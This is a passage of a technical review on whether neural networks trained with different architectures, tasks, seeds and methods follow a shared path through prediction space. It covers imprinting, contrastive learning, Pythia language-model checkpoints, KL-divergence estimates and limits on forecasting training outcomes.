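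*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compared rich and lazy learning on small logical tasks. Rich networks became sensitive to input changes mainly near the boundaries between classes, while lazy networks were sensitive across the whole input range, in a random-looking pattern. The rich networks' loss fell only slightly later, so networks with similar loss curves can relate inputs to one another in quite different ways.

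Some recent theory covers nonlinear networks, but it describes their weights rather than their predictions. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) finds that the weights of two-layer networks change mostly along a few directions. Those directions depend on the initial weights, so the result does not explain why runs with different initializations make similar predictions. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) proves that the architecture divides weight space into separate regions that idealized gradient descent cannot leave, whatever the data and the loss. The architecture therefore constrains training, as the task does, but a restricted set of weights can still produce a wide range of predictions.

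As of December 2026, no published work appears to extend the bounds on predictions to networks that learn features. Researchers could still test the central idea by computing $K_t$ for several architectures on the same images at equal progress. If the leading eigenvectors were similar and the residuals lay mostly along them, the linear theory would help explain the shared path even though each network's kernel changes during training.

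## Other tasks and other ways of training

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet maps each compare networks trained on the same labels, so the shared surface could be specific to one labelled dataset. To test this, Ramesh and colleagues trained networks on different sets of classes and with methods that use few labels or none. To compare these networks, they first had to represent the predictions in one space, because a network trained to distinguish 118 kinds of dog outputs 118 probabilities, while one trained on all of ImageNet outputs 1,000.

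### Imprinting a new output layer

They used a method called imprinting, which replaces only the final layer of a network. The earlier layers turn an image x into a list of features φ(x), and the final layer multiplies these by a weight vector for each class to get the raw outputs. To imprint a class c, one adds up the features of labelled images of that class and scales the sum to length 1:

$$w_c=\frac{h_c}{\|h_c\|},\qquad h_c=\sum_{x\text{ in class }c}\varphi(x)$$

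Suppose a network has two features, which sum to (8, 4) over the car images and (2, 8) over the cat images. The weight vectors are then (0.89, 0.45) for car and (0.24, 0.97) for cat. An image with features (4, 2) gets raw outputs of 4.47 for car and 2.91 for cat, and the softmax gives car a probability of 0.83.

To compare networks trained on different classes, such as animals and vehicles, Ramesh and colleagues imprint every checkpoint with the union of all the classes, which here is the whole of CIFAR-10. If they imprinted only one network with the other's classes, the distance would generally depend on which network they chose. Progress and trajectory distance can then be calculated as before.

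### What imprinting can hide or add

Imprinting does not capture some differences between networks. Rotating all the features leaves the predictions unchanged, so two networks that store the same information along different axes are mapped to the same point. This is desirable when comparing predictions.

A drawback of imprinting is that it supplies labels that were not in the network's training data. A dog classifier was not trained on pianos, but its imprinted version uses the average features of labelled pianos. Its progress on pianos therefore measures how well its features separate pianos from other things once labels are provided. Even random features can separate some classes, so the fair baseline is an untrained network with an imprinted output layer rather than uniform guessing.

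Imprinting also changes how confident the predictions are. Doubling the features in the example to (8, 4) would raise the probability of "car" from 0.83 to 0.96. In ordinary training, the final layer can adjust for the scale of the features, but imprinted weights always have length 1. Some of the distance between two imprinted networks may therefore reflect only a difference in the scale of their features.

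Finally, one average describes a class poorly if its features form several clusters. In *Robust Weight Imprinting*, Westerhoff, Atefi and colleagues (2025) tested four networks pretrained on ImageNet on 12 tasks made from photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Mean accuracy was 86.8% with one imprinted average per class and 91.1% with 20, compared with 94.5% for a final layer fitted by least squares to all classes together. Ramesh and colleagues found imprinting close to the best final layer in their experiments. Still, a network trained on unrelated classes is less likely to gather a new class into one tight cluster, so imprinting may understate how useful its features are.

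### Six sets of classes on one map

In the main experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on six sets of ImageNet classes, with five initializations each. The sets included dogs, vertebrates, "instruments" (vehicles, devices and clothing), 333 random classes and all of ImageNet. They saved 61 checkpoints per run, imprinted all 1,830 checkpoints with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and added 100 points along the average trajectory for each set. Three axes explained 80% of the stress on the test images.

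By the earlier calculation for random walks, three axes would explain about 5% for 30 independent walks. A stricter comparison gives each set of classes its own path. If these six paths were straight, equally long and left ignorance at right angles to one another, three axes would still explain only 36%. The real paths therefore share directions across tasks as well as across initializations.

Some of this sharing is expected because the sets overlap. All dogs are vertebrates, and the full dataset contains every other set. The networks also had the same architecture and training recipe, so the experiment does not show whether the surface stays low-dimensional when tasks and architectures vary together.

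### Progress on classes outside the training set

Networks trained only on dogs made 63% as much progress on the whole of ImageNet as networks trained on all of it. Those trained on 333 random classes made 92% as much. Training on the random classes also led to more progress on unseen classes than training on vertebrates or instruments did. ImageNet has a similar number of vertebrate classes to the random set, so the number of classes can't explain that difference, but their diversity probably does.

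These percentages measure progress, not accuracy, and progress can be high despite many errors. The networks trained on dogs had features that were useful well beyond dogs, but 63% was not their accuracy on ImageNet.

Paths for different tasks run close together at first and separate later. Up to a progress of about 0.25, networks trained on vertebrates were at least as close to networks trained on conveyances, such as cars and planes, as networks trained on all of ImageNet were. The later distances partly match WordNet, the database of words arranged by meaning from which ImageNet takes its classes. The paths for conveyances and instruments were closer to each other than to those for animals, and the paths for dogs, reptiles and birds were closer to one another than to those for invertebrates.

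Ramesh and colleagues speculate that visual features and word meanings share some structure. A simpler explanation is that related things look alike and often appear in similar surroundings. The comparison also covers only a few chosen branches of WordNet, with no overall measure of how well the two trees agree.

How far a network moves from the usual path when it switches tasks also depends on how long it has already trained. Ramesh and colleagues took CIFAR-10 networks from different stages of training and fine-tuned them to distinguish only airplanes from automobiles, or birds from cats. Networks taken early moved far from the usual path, and some lost progress on the full task, while fully trained networks hardly moved. The fully trained networks had already learned both pairs of classes, so this does not show what would happen with new classes.

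### Learning with few labels or none

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. SimCLR, a contrastive method, makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It trains the network to give the two copies similar features and other images different ones. Ramesh and colleagues compared SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with supervised training, Barlow Twins (another method that compares altered copies) and FixMatch, which is semi-supervised. FixMatch had labels for 2,500 of the 50,000 training images and learned from the rest by making its predictions consistent across altered copies.

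On the InPCA map, all these methods followed paths similar to the supervised one. FixMatch started further away but moved closer as training went on. After imprinting, SimCLR reached 87.4% accuracy, about 7 percentage points below supervised training.

The distances are weaker evidence than the map that the paths are similar. The average SimCLR and supervised paths were about 20 tube radii apart, where the tube radius is the largest distance of any of the five initializations from their average. The paths are therefore easy to tell apart, though they may still be close in absolute terms because the tubes may be very thin. The contrastive method may not account for all of the gap, since the SimCLR networks were ResNet-18s trained with Adam, while the supervised ones were Wide ResNets, a variant with wider layers, trained with SGD.

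The choice of classes mattered less when networks were trained without labels. SimCLR networks trained on only two classes (airplanes and automobiles, birds and cats, or ships and trucks) stayed fairly close to one another. They also resembled SimCLR networks trained on all ten classes up to a progress of about 0.4, but did not continue to truth. Supervised networks trained on two classes moved much further from the ten-class SimCLR path.

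Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They trained ResNet-50s with the same initial weights, batches and image alterations, changing only the loss. They compared features using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely two networks agree on which images are similar.

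One supervised loss differed from the contrastive loss only in not pushing images of the same class apart. After 1,000 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the features from these two losses had a CKA of 0.87. Another supervised loss pulled all images of a class together, and its features had a CKA of 0.043 with the contrastive ones. Features from ordinary cross-entropy training agreed modestly with the contrastive ones. The agreement between the contrastive loss and the first supervised loss, which was the closest, declined when training continued much longer, and their weights moved apart throughout training.

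The exact loss function can therefore matter more than whether training uses labels. Luthra and colleagues measured features, not predictions, but their result is a reason to doubt that contrastive and supervised paths stay close in general.

### Meta-learning and the length of a path

Training methods can also differ in how directly they move through prediction space. One can compare them by the Fisher length of their trajectories:

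$$\text{Length}(\tau)\approx\sum_k\sqrt{8\,d_B(P_k,P_{k+1})}$$

Here $P_k$ and $P_{k+1}$ are the predictions of consecutive checkpoints. With ten classes, the geodesic from ignorance to truth has length $2\arccos(1/\sqrt{10})$, or 2.50.

A training path can be much longer than the geodesic and still stay close to it. For example, a run that zigzags across the geodesic, with one checkpoint for each of 750 epochs, would need an average step of 0.13 to be 40 times as long as the geodesic. It would then swing only about 0.07 to either side, which is a Bhattacharyya distance of about 0.0006, far below the tube width of 0.05 in the original CIFAR-10 experiment. The measured length also depends on how often checkpoints are saved, because widely spaced checkpoints miss the zigzags.

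Ramesh and colleagues used length to study episodic meta-learning, which prepares a network to learn new tasks from a few examples. Each training step draws k classes and averages the features of a few labelled images from each. It then adjusts the network so that the features of other images lie near the average for their class. They tried this on CIFAR-10 with k = 2 and k = 5.

With two classes at a time, the trajectory was about 40 times as long as that of supervised training. It was also far from the supervised path at equal progress for much of the way, so small zigzags alone do not explain the extra length. Three axes explained only 41% of the stress on this map, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to larger fluctuations in other directions. With five classes at a time, the path stayed close to the supervised one for almost all of training.

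Ramesh and colleagues conclude that meta-learning takes a very different path but eventually fits similar models. The two cases support this less well than the summary suggests, because the network with the long path did not reach good test accuracy on all ten classes, and the one that did took nearly the usual path.

It is still true in general that similar end points do not require similar paths. In the earlier linear model, ordinary and spectral gradient descent reach the same weights by different routes. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, gives evidence from the internal features of small nonlinear networks. She divided the length of each path by the direct distance between its ends, so a ratio of 1 means a straight path. When networks trained with different optimizers had all reached about 72% accuracy, the average ratio was 2.1 for SGD and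 2.7 for Adam.

Among networks learning equally complex tasks, those with less direct paths, as measured by this ratio, changed more during 30 further epochs and were more sensitive to small changes in their weights. The distance between the start and the end of the path predicted neither. So two equally accurate networks can still differ in ways related to the paths they took during training.

### Why features for one task help with another

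A dog classifier's features could be useful for other classes because images contain the same information many times over. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) split images into frequency bands, from smooth large-scale variation to fine detail, and trained networks on one band at a time. On ImageNet, networks trained on any one band were more than 60% accurate, even with a band of fine detail in which people could not recognize the objects. They found similar redundancy in estimating depth and motion, labelling regions of a scene and telling animal calls apart.

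The redundancy has limits. When CIFAR-10 images were divided into bands by how much each component varied, the band with the least variation gave only 20% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet images rely mostly on low frequencies. Their accuracy fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing, when the researchers removed those frequencies from the test images. Without this common reliance, a shared path would be more surprising, because the frequency bands are redundant and different networks could succeed using different ones. Gradient descent learns fastest from the directions in which images vary most, as the linear theory predicts. If those directions help with many tasks, runs on different tasks should start out together and separate later, as they do on the ImageNet map. A direct test would train networks on separate bands and compare their trajectories.

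Networks rely on low frequencies even when this makes them less accurate. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images in which texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples and fabrics. Removing a few of the lowest frequencies before training improved accuracy on these images by up to 10%, but by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10. They reached similar conclusions with convolutional networks and vision transformers, which fits the idea that different architectures begin by learning the same parts of the input.

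Not every perception task is redundant. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, found that the components with the most variation were enough to read handwriting, while those with the least were almost useless. They also pretrained networks of one architecture on the same handwriting without transcriptions, froze them, and trained a small text reader on their features. The reader got 5.5% of characters wrong when the network had learned to fill in hidden parts of the image, and 19.2% when it had been trained with a contrastive method. The similarity between contrastive and supervised paths on CIFAR-10 may therefore not extend to handwriting.

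## Tests on language models

A language model is also a classifier. Its input is the text up to some position, its classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the correct label is the token that comes next. Most of the procedure for image classifiers therefore applies, but the measure of progress has to change because nobody can predict text with certainty.

### Adapting the procedure

To define a prediction space, one picks N token positions in a fixed set of texts and records the probability each checkpoint gives to every possible next token. Much of the research uses the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints from throughout training. The models' vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 5,000 positions give a space of about 250 million dimensions. Pairwise Bhattacharyya distances, InPCA and explained stress need only these probabilities, so they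 apply unchanged. Ignorance still corresponds to uniform guessing, which here gives a loss of log 50,000, or about 10.8.

Comparing model families is harder because models with different vocabularies split the same text into different tokens, so their predictions are not distributions over the same classes. One can either compare models within one family or compare the probabilities that models assign to whole texts.

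Training no longer approaches truth, the point that gives every actual next token probability 1. If ten continuations are equally likely at every position, the best possible model gives each of them probability 0.1. Its loss is then log 10, or 2.3, and its distance from truth is 1.15. It could get closer only by memorizing the texts.

Progress along the geodesic from ignorance to truth also becomes a poor measure of how far training has advanced. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a model that narrows every next token down to 100 equally likely candidates already has a progress of 0.73. With ten candidates its progress is 0.97, and with two it is 0.997. Ruling out most of the vocabulary accounts for most of the progress, and much of what a language model learns would therefore fall within the last few percent.

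One substitute is a geodesic that ends at the predictions of a strong reference model, although this would favour models that resemble the reference. Matching checkpoints by their loss on unseen text is simpler, and *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) gives some support for it. They studied checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 175 billion weights and were trained on the same data. When they plotted how well the models predicted particular groups of tokens against overall loss, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped.

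Larger models also stagnated on the tokens where a model with 1.3 billion weights had stopped improving after 10% of its training. Smaller models were still improving on tokens where the largest model had stagnated. This would be expected if small models were at an earlier point on the same path. However, the curves are averages over many tokens, and all the models come from one family. The overlap was also weaker on text that the researchers generated to suit a small model better than a large one.

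### Comparing models by the probability of whole texts

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares 1,018 finished models from many families. It describes each model i by its log-likelihood vector, which lists the logarithm $\ell_i(x)$ of the probability that the model gives to each of 10,000 passages x. The passages average 972 bytes and come from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text.

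Two subtractions turn these vectors into coordinates. The first removes each model's average over the passages, and the second removes each passage's average over the models. With N now the number of passages, the resulting vectors $q_i$ satisfy

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j)\approx \operatorname{Var}_x\bigl(\ell_i(x)-\ell_j(x)\bigr)\approx\frac{\|q_i-q_j\|^2}{N}$$

The KL divergence is about half the variance of the log-likelihood difference $r=\ell_i(x)-\ell_j(x)$ when $r$ is small, because probabilities add up to 1. If x is drawn from model i, the KL divergence is the average of $r$. The average of $e^{-r}$ is the total probability under model j, which is 1. For small $r$, $e^{-r}\approx 1-r+r^2/2$, so the average of $r$ is about half the average of $r^2$. This is nearly half the variance, since the average of $r$ is much smaller than its spread. The method uses real passages instead of text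 drawn from model i, so it also requires both models to be close to the true distribution of text.

This approach needs no shared vocabulary, and each model has to process each passage only once. Dividing the divergence by the average passage length gives a result in bits per byte.

The first 42 dimensions of the map contain 90% of the variance, and the first 82 contain 95%. With ordinary PCA on the CIFAR-10 training images, three dimensions were enough for 91%. But the language models had finished training and had learned from different data, so these results are not evidence about whether training runs share a path.

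### Distances along the Pythia runs

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, applied the same method to checkpoints of Pythia models in five sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also used seven extra runs of the smallest size from *PolyPythias*, in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained small Pythia models with different random seeds, changing the initial weights and the order of the data. The table gives median divergences, with some other comparisons for scale.

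| Models compared | Estimated KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Different seeds at the end of training | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Different sizes at the end of training | 0.48 (range 0.15 to 1.7) |
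| Random pairs within a model family | 0.95 |
| Random pairs from any families | 2.2 |

Runs that differ only in their seed therefore finish closer together than most other pairs of models, but not at the same point. The distance between them is about ten times the distance a run covers in 1,000 steps late in training, and a run doesn't seem to move far enough to close this gap. For the 410-million-weight model, the squared distance from a late checkpoint grew roughly as the 0.15th power of the number of steps, so it was only about 1.4 times as large after 10,000 steps as after 1,000.

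The weights' squared distance grew almost in proportion to time, as in a random walk, while the predictions changed little. This is further evidence that a network's weights are a poor guide to its predictions.

Models of neighbouring sizes can be almost as close as models trained with different seeds. The models with 1 and 1.4 billion weights are 0.15 apart. This may be partly because the original Pythia models were all trained on the data in the same order, while the models with extra seeds were not.

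The distances between model sizes also fit the idea that larger models are further along a common direction. From smallest to largest, the four steps between neighbouring sizes are 0.28, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.21. These distances behave like squared lengths, so the smallest and largest models would be 0.85 apart if the steps pointed in unrelated directions and 3.4 apart if they all pointed the same way. They are 1.7 apart, so the steps partly line up. But Kishino and colleagues compared the models at the end of training rather than at equal loss, so the distances reflect differences in both progress and path.

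The method is least reliable early in training, when the models are far from the true distribution of text. For example, if one checkpoint gives every token a log-probability 1 higher than another, and half the passages have 200 tokens and half have 300, the log-likelihoods differ by 200 or 300. The variance of these differences is 2,500, so the estimated divergence is 1,250 per passage, although the average difference is only 250. If every passage had 250 tokens, the estimate would be zero. During the first 1,430 steps, most estimates between successive checkpoints exceed 10 bits per byte, and it is safer not to treat these as actual KL divergences.

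Most of the published pictures of these runs use t-SNE, which distorts long distances, so they do not measure dimension as InPCA does. Kishino and colleagues attribute some jumps and a spiral in the pictures to t-SNE. When they applied ordinary PCA to all five model sizes together, the runs nearly coincided on the leading components and separated on lower ones, such as the eleventh and twelfth. This resembles the image-classification result, but the very large early movements probably determine the leading components, and the comparison is only visual.

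### Seeds converge, separate and partly converge again

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart seeds are throughout training. They used five runs each of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, and calculated the KL divergence between full next-token predictions at 4,662 positions. They found four phases:

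- Until about step 16, all the models predict nearly uniformly.
- From step 16 to 256, they become much more alike as they learn how common each token is.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they move sharply apart as they start to use context.
- After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster.

In the second phase, language models learn the best constant answer, which is to predict tokens by their overall frequencies, whatever the context. Image classifiers on CIFAR-10 already start near their best constant answer, but language models have to move there from uniform guessing. All runs therefore share an early part of the path, even if they later learn to use context differently.

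The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the models came closer to real text while moving away from one another. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they started. Predictions agreed well for common words such as "the", but for rare tokens they were further apart at the end than at the start. Models that fill in masked words also moved apart and then slowly came back together, although their first checkpoints came too late to show the earlier phases.

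This is the strongest evidence against a simple claim that language-model runs stay close together, though two features of the comparison may exaggerate the separation. First, Fehlauer and colleagues compared runs at equal numbers of steps, so small differences in how fast the runs learned would separate them while the loss was falling quickly. Such differences are unlikely to explain the distances at the end, when predictions change slowly. Second, one of their five runs with 410 million weights is a known outlier, so ordinary runs of that size probably end closer together than the average distance.

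The outlier is one of two that van der Wal and colleagues found among their 50 runs. Both had sudden spikes in their loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Statistics of their weights became abnormal well before their accuracy fell, but predicting a run's final accuracy from these statistics required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Kishino and colleagues also found both runs far from the others and left them out of their main comparison. Excluding them makes the seeds look more alike than they would in a complete sample.

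Van der Wal and colleagues also measured how closely the runs agreed in their answers to multiple-choice science questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect that agreement peaked because all the models initially defaulted to the same wrong answers. Runs can therefore have similar accuracy and still disagree on many questions.

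### Different architectures and the order of abilities

Michaelov and colleagues ran the closest equivalent to the comparison of image-classifier architectures. They trained six copies each of a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model. The last two carry forward a summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token. For each seed, they used the same text in the same order for all three architectures. From step 80 onwards, the models' log-probabilities for the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures.

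The two studies measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the sharp separation between Pythia seeds. As Fehlauer and colleagues point out, two models that predict only word frequencies would correlate almost perfectly even if one were much more confident than the other. The correlation also does not measure how a model divides the remaining probability among the other words. The models were small, with 130 to 169 million weights, and were trained for only 4,000 steps.

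The same study contains something close to a test of dimension. For each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues tried to reproduce the log-probabilities of about 78,000 words as a weighted sum of three quantities:

- how common the word is
- how often it follows the preceding four words
- how similar its meaning is to that of its context.

If the fit were perfect, every checkpoint would lie in a space with four directions, one for each quantity and one for a constant. At its best, early in training, the fit explained 86–98% of the variance, depending on the model. For the largest models, which had up to 12 billion weights, it later explained only about half. The early part of the path is therefore close to low-dimensional by this measure. Later, a large share of the variation lies outside these directions, and the fits do not show whether different runs share it.

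Comparing the order in which models learn abilities is coarser but covers longer training. Liu and colleagues studied 91 simple tasks and found that models from four families learned to copy text first, then to change the form of words, then to translate, and then to perform harder combinations of skills. The families had learned from different data, so the common order does not depend on one exact training set. For 54 of 76 combined tasks, the models learned the combined task no earlier than either of the simpler tasks that make it up.

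The high rank correlation between models, mentioned earlier, reflects both the order in which they learned tasks and which tasks they learned at all. Liu and colleagues tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, so having the same unlearned tasks also raises the correlation between two models. Models can also pass the same tasks in the same order and still make different predictions, as the disagreement between Pythia seeds on individual questions illustrates.

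### What a direct replication would require

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used InPCA on the training checkpoints of language models. *Density estimation with LLMs* and Sarfati and colleagues used it to follow the predictions of trained models as the prompt changed.

There is good evidence that language models first learn word frequencies and then use longer contexts, and that different models learn many simple tasks in a similar order. It is less certain that models of different sizes make the same predictions at equal loss, and small models trained from different random seeds can keep making different predictions. It is unknown whether whole training runs lie near one low-dimensional surface.

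A first replication could use existing checkpoints, without training any models. The 50 Pythia runs with different seeds share a vocabulary and have 154 checkpoints each, or 7,700 in all. One could compute the Bhattacharyya distances between their predictions at a few thousand positions in unseen text, build the InPCA map, and measure how far apart the runs are at equal loss. The 18 models of Michaelov and colleagues would allow a similar test across architectures, though only for early training.

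The models all move from uniform guessing to predicting word frequencies, which could make such a map look low-dimensional whatever happened later. The calculation should therefore be repeated using only checkpoints after about step 2,000. It should also include the outlier runs and report rare and common tokens separately, because an average over all tokens would hide much of the disagreement.

Testing reinforcement learning after pretraining needs a different design. This training raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward, and different responses may earn the same reward. Two runs could become certain of different correct solutions to a mathematics problem, and the Bhattacharyya distance between them would then be infinite. Runs that start from the same pretrained model also start with the same predictions, so closeness early in training is to be expected.

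*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) proposes one possible distance for such models. It represents each of 552 models as a vector of the log-probabilities the model gives to fixed responses to fixed prompts. Squared distances between these vectors approximate the KL divergence between the models' response distributions, averaged over prompts. The approximation again requires models close to the distribution that produced the responses, and reinforcement learning can move a model far from it. A test should therefore include responses from all the runs being compared. It should also match checkpoints by average reward. It would need several pretrained starting points to show whether runs that begin apart come together, as they did on the image-classification map.

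## What the shared path does and does not let one predict

If most networks follow nearly the same path, the first part of a training run should help predict how that run will end, and so should a complete run of a smaller network. The shared path is most informative about the training loss and errors on new images similar to the training images, and much less informative about behaviour on unusual inputs and how a network works internally.

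### Progress and error at the same moment

Mao and colleagues found that progress correlates strongly with both training error (R² of 0.95) and test error (R² of 0.88) across the CIFAR-10 checkpoints. R² is the share of the variance in error that a fitted line accounts for. They recommend progress as an easy way to judge how close a network is to truth.

An R² of 0.88 still leaves considerable scatter around the fit. The typical scatter is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the standard deviation of the errors, or 35% of it for test error and 22% for training error. If the test errors of all checkpoints had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, for example, the scatter would be about 9 points, which is more than the gap between several of the architectures at the end of training. Much of the correlation probably comes from the contrast between untrained networks, which get 90% of images wrong,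 and trained ones. All architectures have similar progress at high error, but at low error the AllCNNs have unusually low progress and the large ResNets unusually high progress, so progress is a poor guide for choosing between finished networks.

Progress along the shared path identified the best of several ways to combine networks. Mao and colleagues used six kinds of average to combine the probabilities from 30 runs of one AllCNN configuration. The harmonic mean gave the most progress on the test images and the lowest test error, 18.9%, compared with 25.0% for the usual arithmetic mean.

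All these results relate two quantities at the same moment, so none of them is a forecast. Calculating a checkpoint's progress on test images requires the correct labels, and anyone who has the labels can count the errors directly.

### What a real forecast would involve

A real forecast would hold back some of the runs and predict them from the others. With the CIFAR-10 data, one could proceed as follows:

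1. Set aside all the ConvMixer runs. For each test image, average the predictions of the other five architectures at each level of progress.
2. Follow a ConvMixer until it reaches a progress of, say, 0.3, and measure how its predictions differ from that average.
3. Predict the class probabilities it will give to each image at a chosen later epoch. This requires predicting both its pace and its path.
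4. Measure the Bhattacharyya distance between the predicted and actual probabilities.

The forecast should beat simple alternatives, such as assuming that the network stops changing or that it follows the geodesic. Other ConvMixer runs with different initializations would show how accurate a forecast could reasonably be. Forecasting predictions on test images is harder than on training images, because a well-trained network can be expected to end near truth on the images it trained on. Forecasting positions on an InPCA map is not enough, because very different predictions can share the same position on the first few axes.

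The published distance between two configurations at equal progress is typically about 0.15 on the training images, so using one configuration's path to predict another's would miss by roughly that much. For comparison, the distance between ignorance and truth is 1.15. Any mistake about the network's pace would add to the error.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a forecast. The nearest studies predict a run's loss or accuracy.

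### Forecasts of loss and accuracy

The rescaled loss curves that networks of different sizes share are already useful for forecasting. If small models have 1.2 times their final loss halfway through training, a large model with a loss of 2.4 at that point should finish near 2.0. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for the shared curve to small runs and showed that it lets one stop large tuning runs early. They also detected a numerical fault in a model with 1.8 billion weights because its curve departed from the shared one, well before its raw loss began to rise. Qiu and colleagues found that badly scaled step sizes disrupted the shared curve even among small models whose final losses were almost identical.

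These forecasts need matched training settings, and they work best where the loss falls smoothly. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) examines breaks, where a curve changes its behaviour. In one of its examples, a network is trained to tell whether the number of ones among four particular bits, out of 40, is odd or even. It shows no visible progress for hundreds of steps before it starts to learn. The paper's formula predicted this learning curve, but according to its analysis, one can extrapolate past a break only from measurements sufficiently close to it.

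Reinforcement learning also produces regular curves. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), curves fitted to the first 30% of training on mathematical problems closely matched the rest. A formula fitted to models with up to 32 billion weights also matched the curve of a model with 72 billion, after the researchers adjusted two constants for the larger model. This shows that the curves have the same shape, but the larger model's curve was not predicted from the smaller models alone.

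*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a forecast for a held-out architecture. Hu and colleagues trained a small network to predict how a language model's accuracy on a task will change during training, using 144 runs from the *DataDecide* (2025) collection of models. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted later accuracies on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The standard method, which converts loss to accuracy with a fitted S-shaped curve, had an average error of 3.6 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss.

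The predictor was trained only on data from transformers with up to a billion weights, but it also worked on Pythia models with up to 12 billion and on a 7-billion-weight model that mixes attention with recurrent layers. Its error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, but 5.3 points on a set of yes-or-no questions, where always guessing the average accuracy gave an error of 7.0 points. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the better score 77% of the time.

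One of its inputs was a list of the probabilities the model gave to the correct text at 256,000 positions. This list contains much of the information in the model's position in prediction space, but it accounted for only about 10% of the improvement over the standard method. The rest came from a more flexible predictor and from the model's past accuracies on the task, which helped more than the list did.

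A forecast can be useful without being very accurate. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) predicts the future scores of many simultaneous runs to decide which to continue. But two runs with the same score can make different mistakes.

### How much disagreement a small distance can hide

The same problem affects distances in prediction space, because the Bhattacharyya distance is an average over images. Suppose two ten-class networks make identical predictions on 98% of the images. On the other 2%, they confidently predict different classes, and each spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes. The table shows the distance between them.

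| Confidence of each network | Distance on one disputed image | Average distance over all images |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.24 | 0.025 |
| 99% | 2.59 | 0.052 |
| 99.9% | 3.82 | 0.076 |

At 99% confidence, the average distance is about 0.05, the same as the median tube width on the training images. Two runs of one configuration are typically about 0.1 apart, so they could confidently disagree on 4% of the images. Their real differences are probably less extreme and spread over more images, but the average distance alone does not show this.

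Small groups of images are even less constrained. If a group makes up a fraction f of the images and the overall distance is d, the distance within the group can be as large as d/f. If the group makes up one thousandth of the images and the overall distance is 0.05, this limit is 50, about 20 times the distance that confident disagreement on every image in the group would produce. Two networks could therefore follow the same path by this measure and still confidently disagree on every image of a rare kind.

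Prediction space also covers only the inputs that the researcher chose. If two networks agree on 10,000 images chosen at random from one source, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.03% of other images from that source. This bound does not apply to inputs from other sources.

Two models can make the same predictions on all the training and test data and still disagree on other inputs. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every training and test input. Gradient descent then never changes $w_2$. Two runs that start with $w_2=3$ and $w_2=-3$ can both learn $w_1=1$ and agree on all the data. On an input with $x_1=x_2=1$, the first predicts 4 and the second predicts −2.

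### Small disturbances early in training

Very small changes to a network's weights can make training runs diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, copied each network at some point in training, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies with the same batches and random choices, so only that change could cause any difference between them. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies finish in separate regions of weight space. By 0.5% of the way through, the same change had much less effect. After the halfway point, changes had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to have a measurable effect.

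Kwok and colleagues did not measure the distance between the copies' predictions. They measured the distance between the weights, the similarity of the internal features, and the loss barrier, both before and after reordering the hidden units of one copy to match the other. The barrier is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between two sets of weights θ and θ′:

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\bigr)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Bigr]$$

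Two networks can make the same predictions even if there is a high training-loss barrier between them, because the barrier depends on the loss of networks whose weights lie between theirs. For example, a network might give an image x a raw output of $awx$ for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The weights a = w = 3 and a = w = −3 give exactly the same predictions, and both are almost certain of the correct label, "cat", when x = 1. Halfway between them, both weights are zero and the network gives each class a probability of 1/2, so the barrier is about 0.69.

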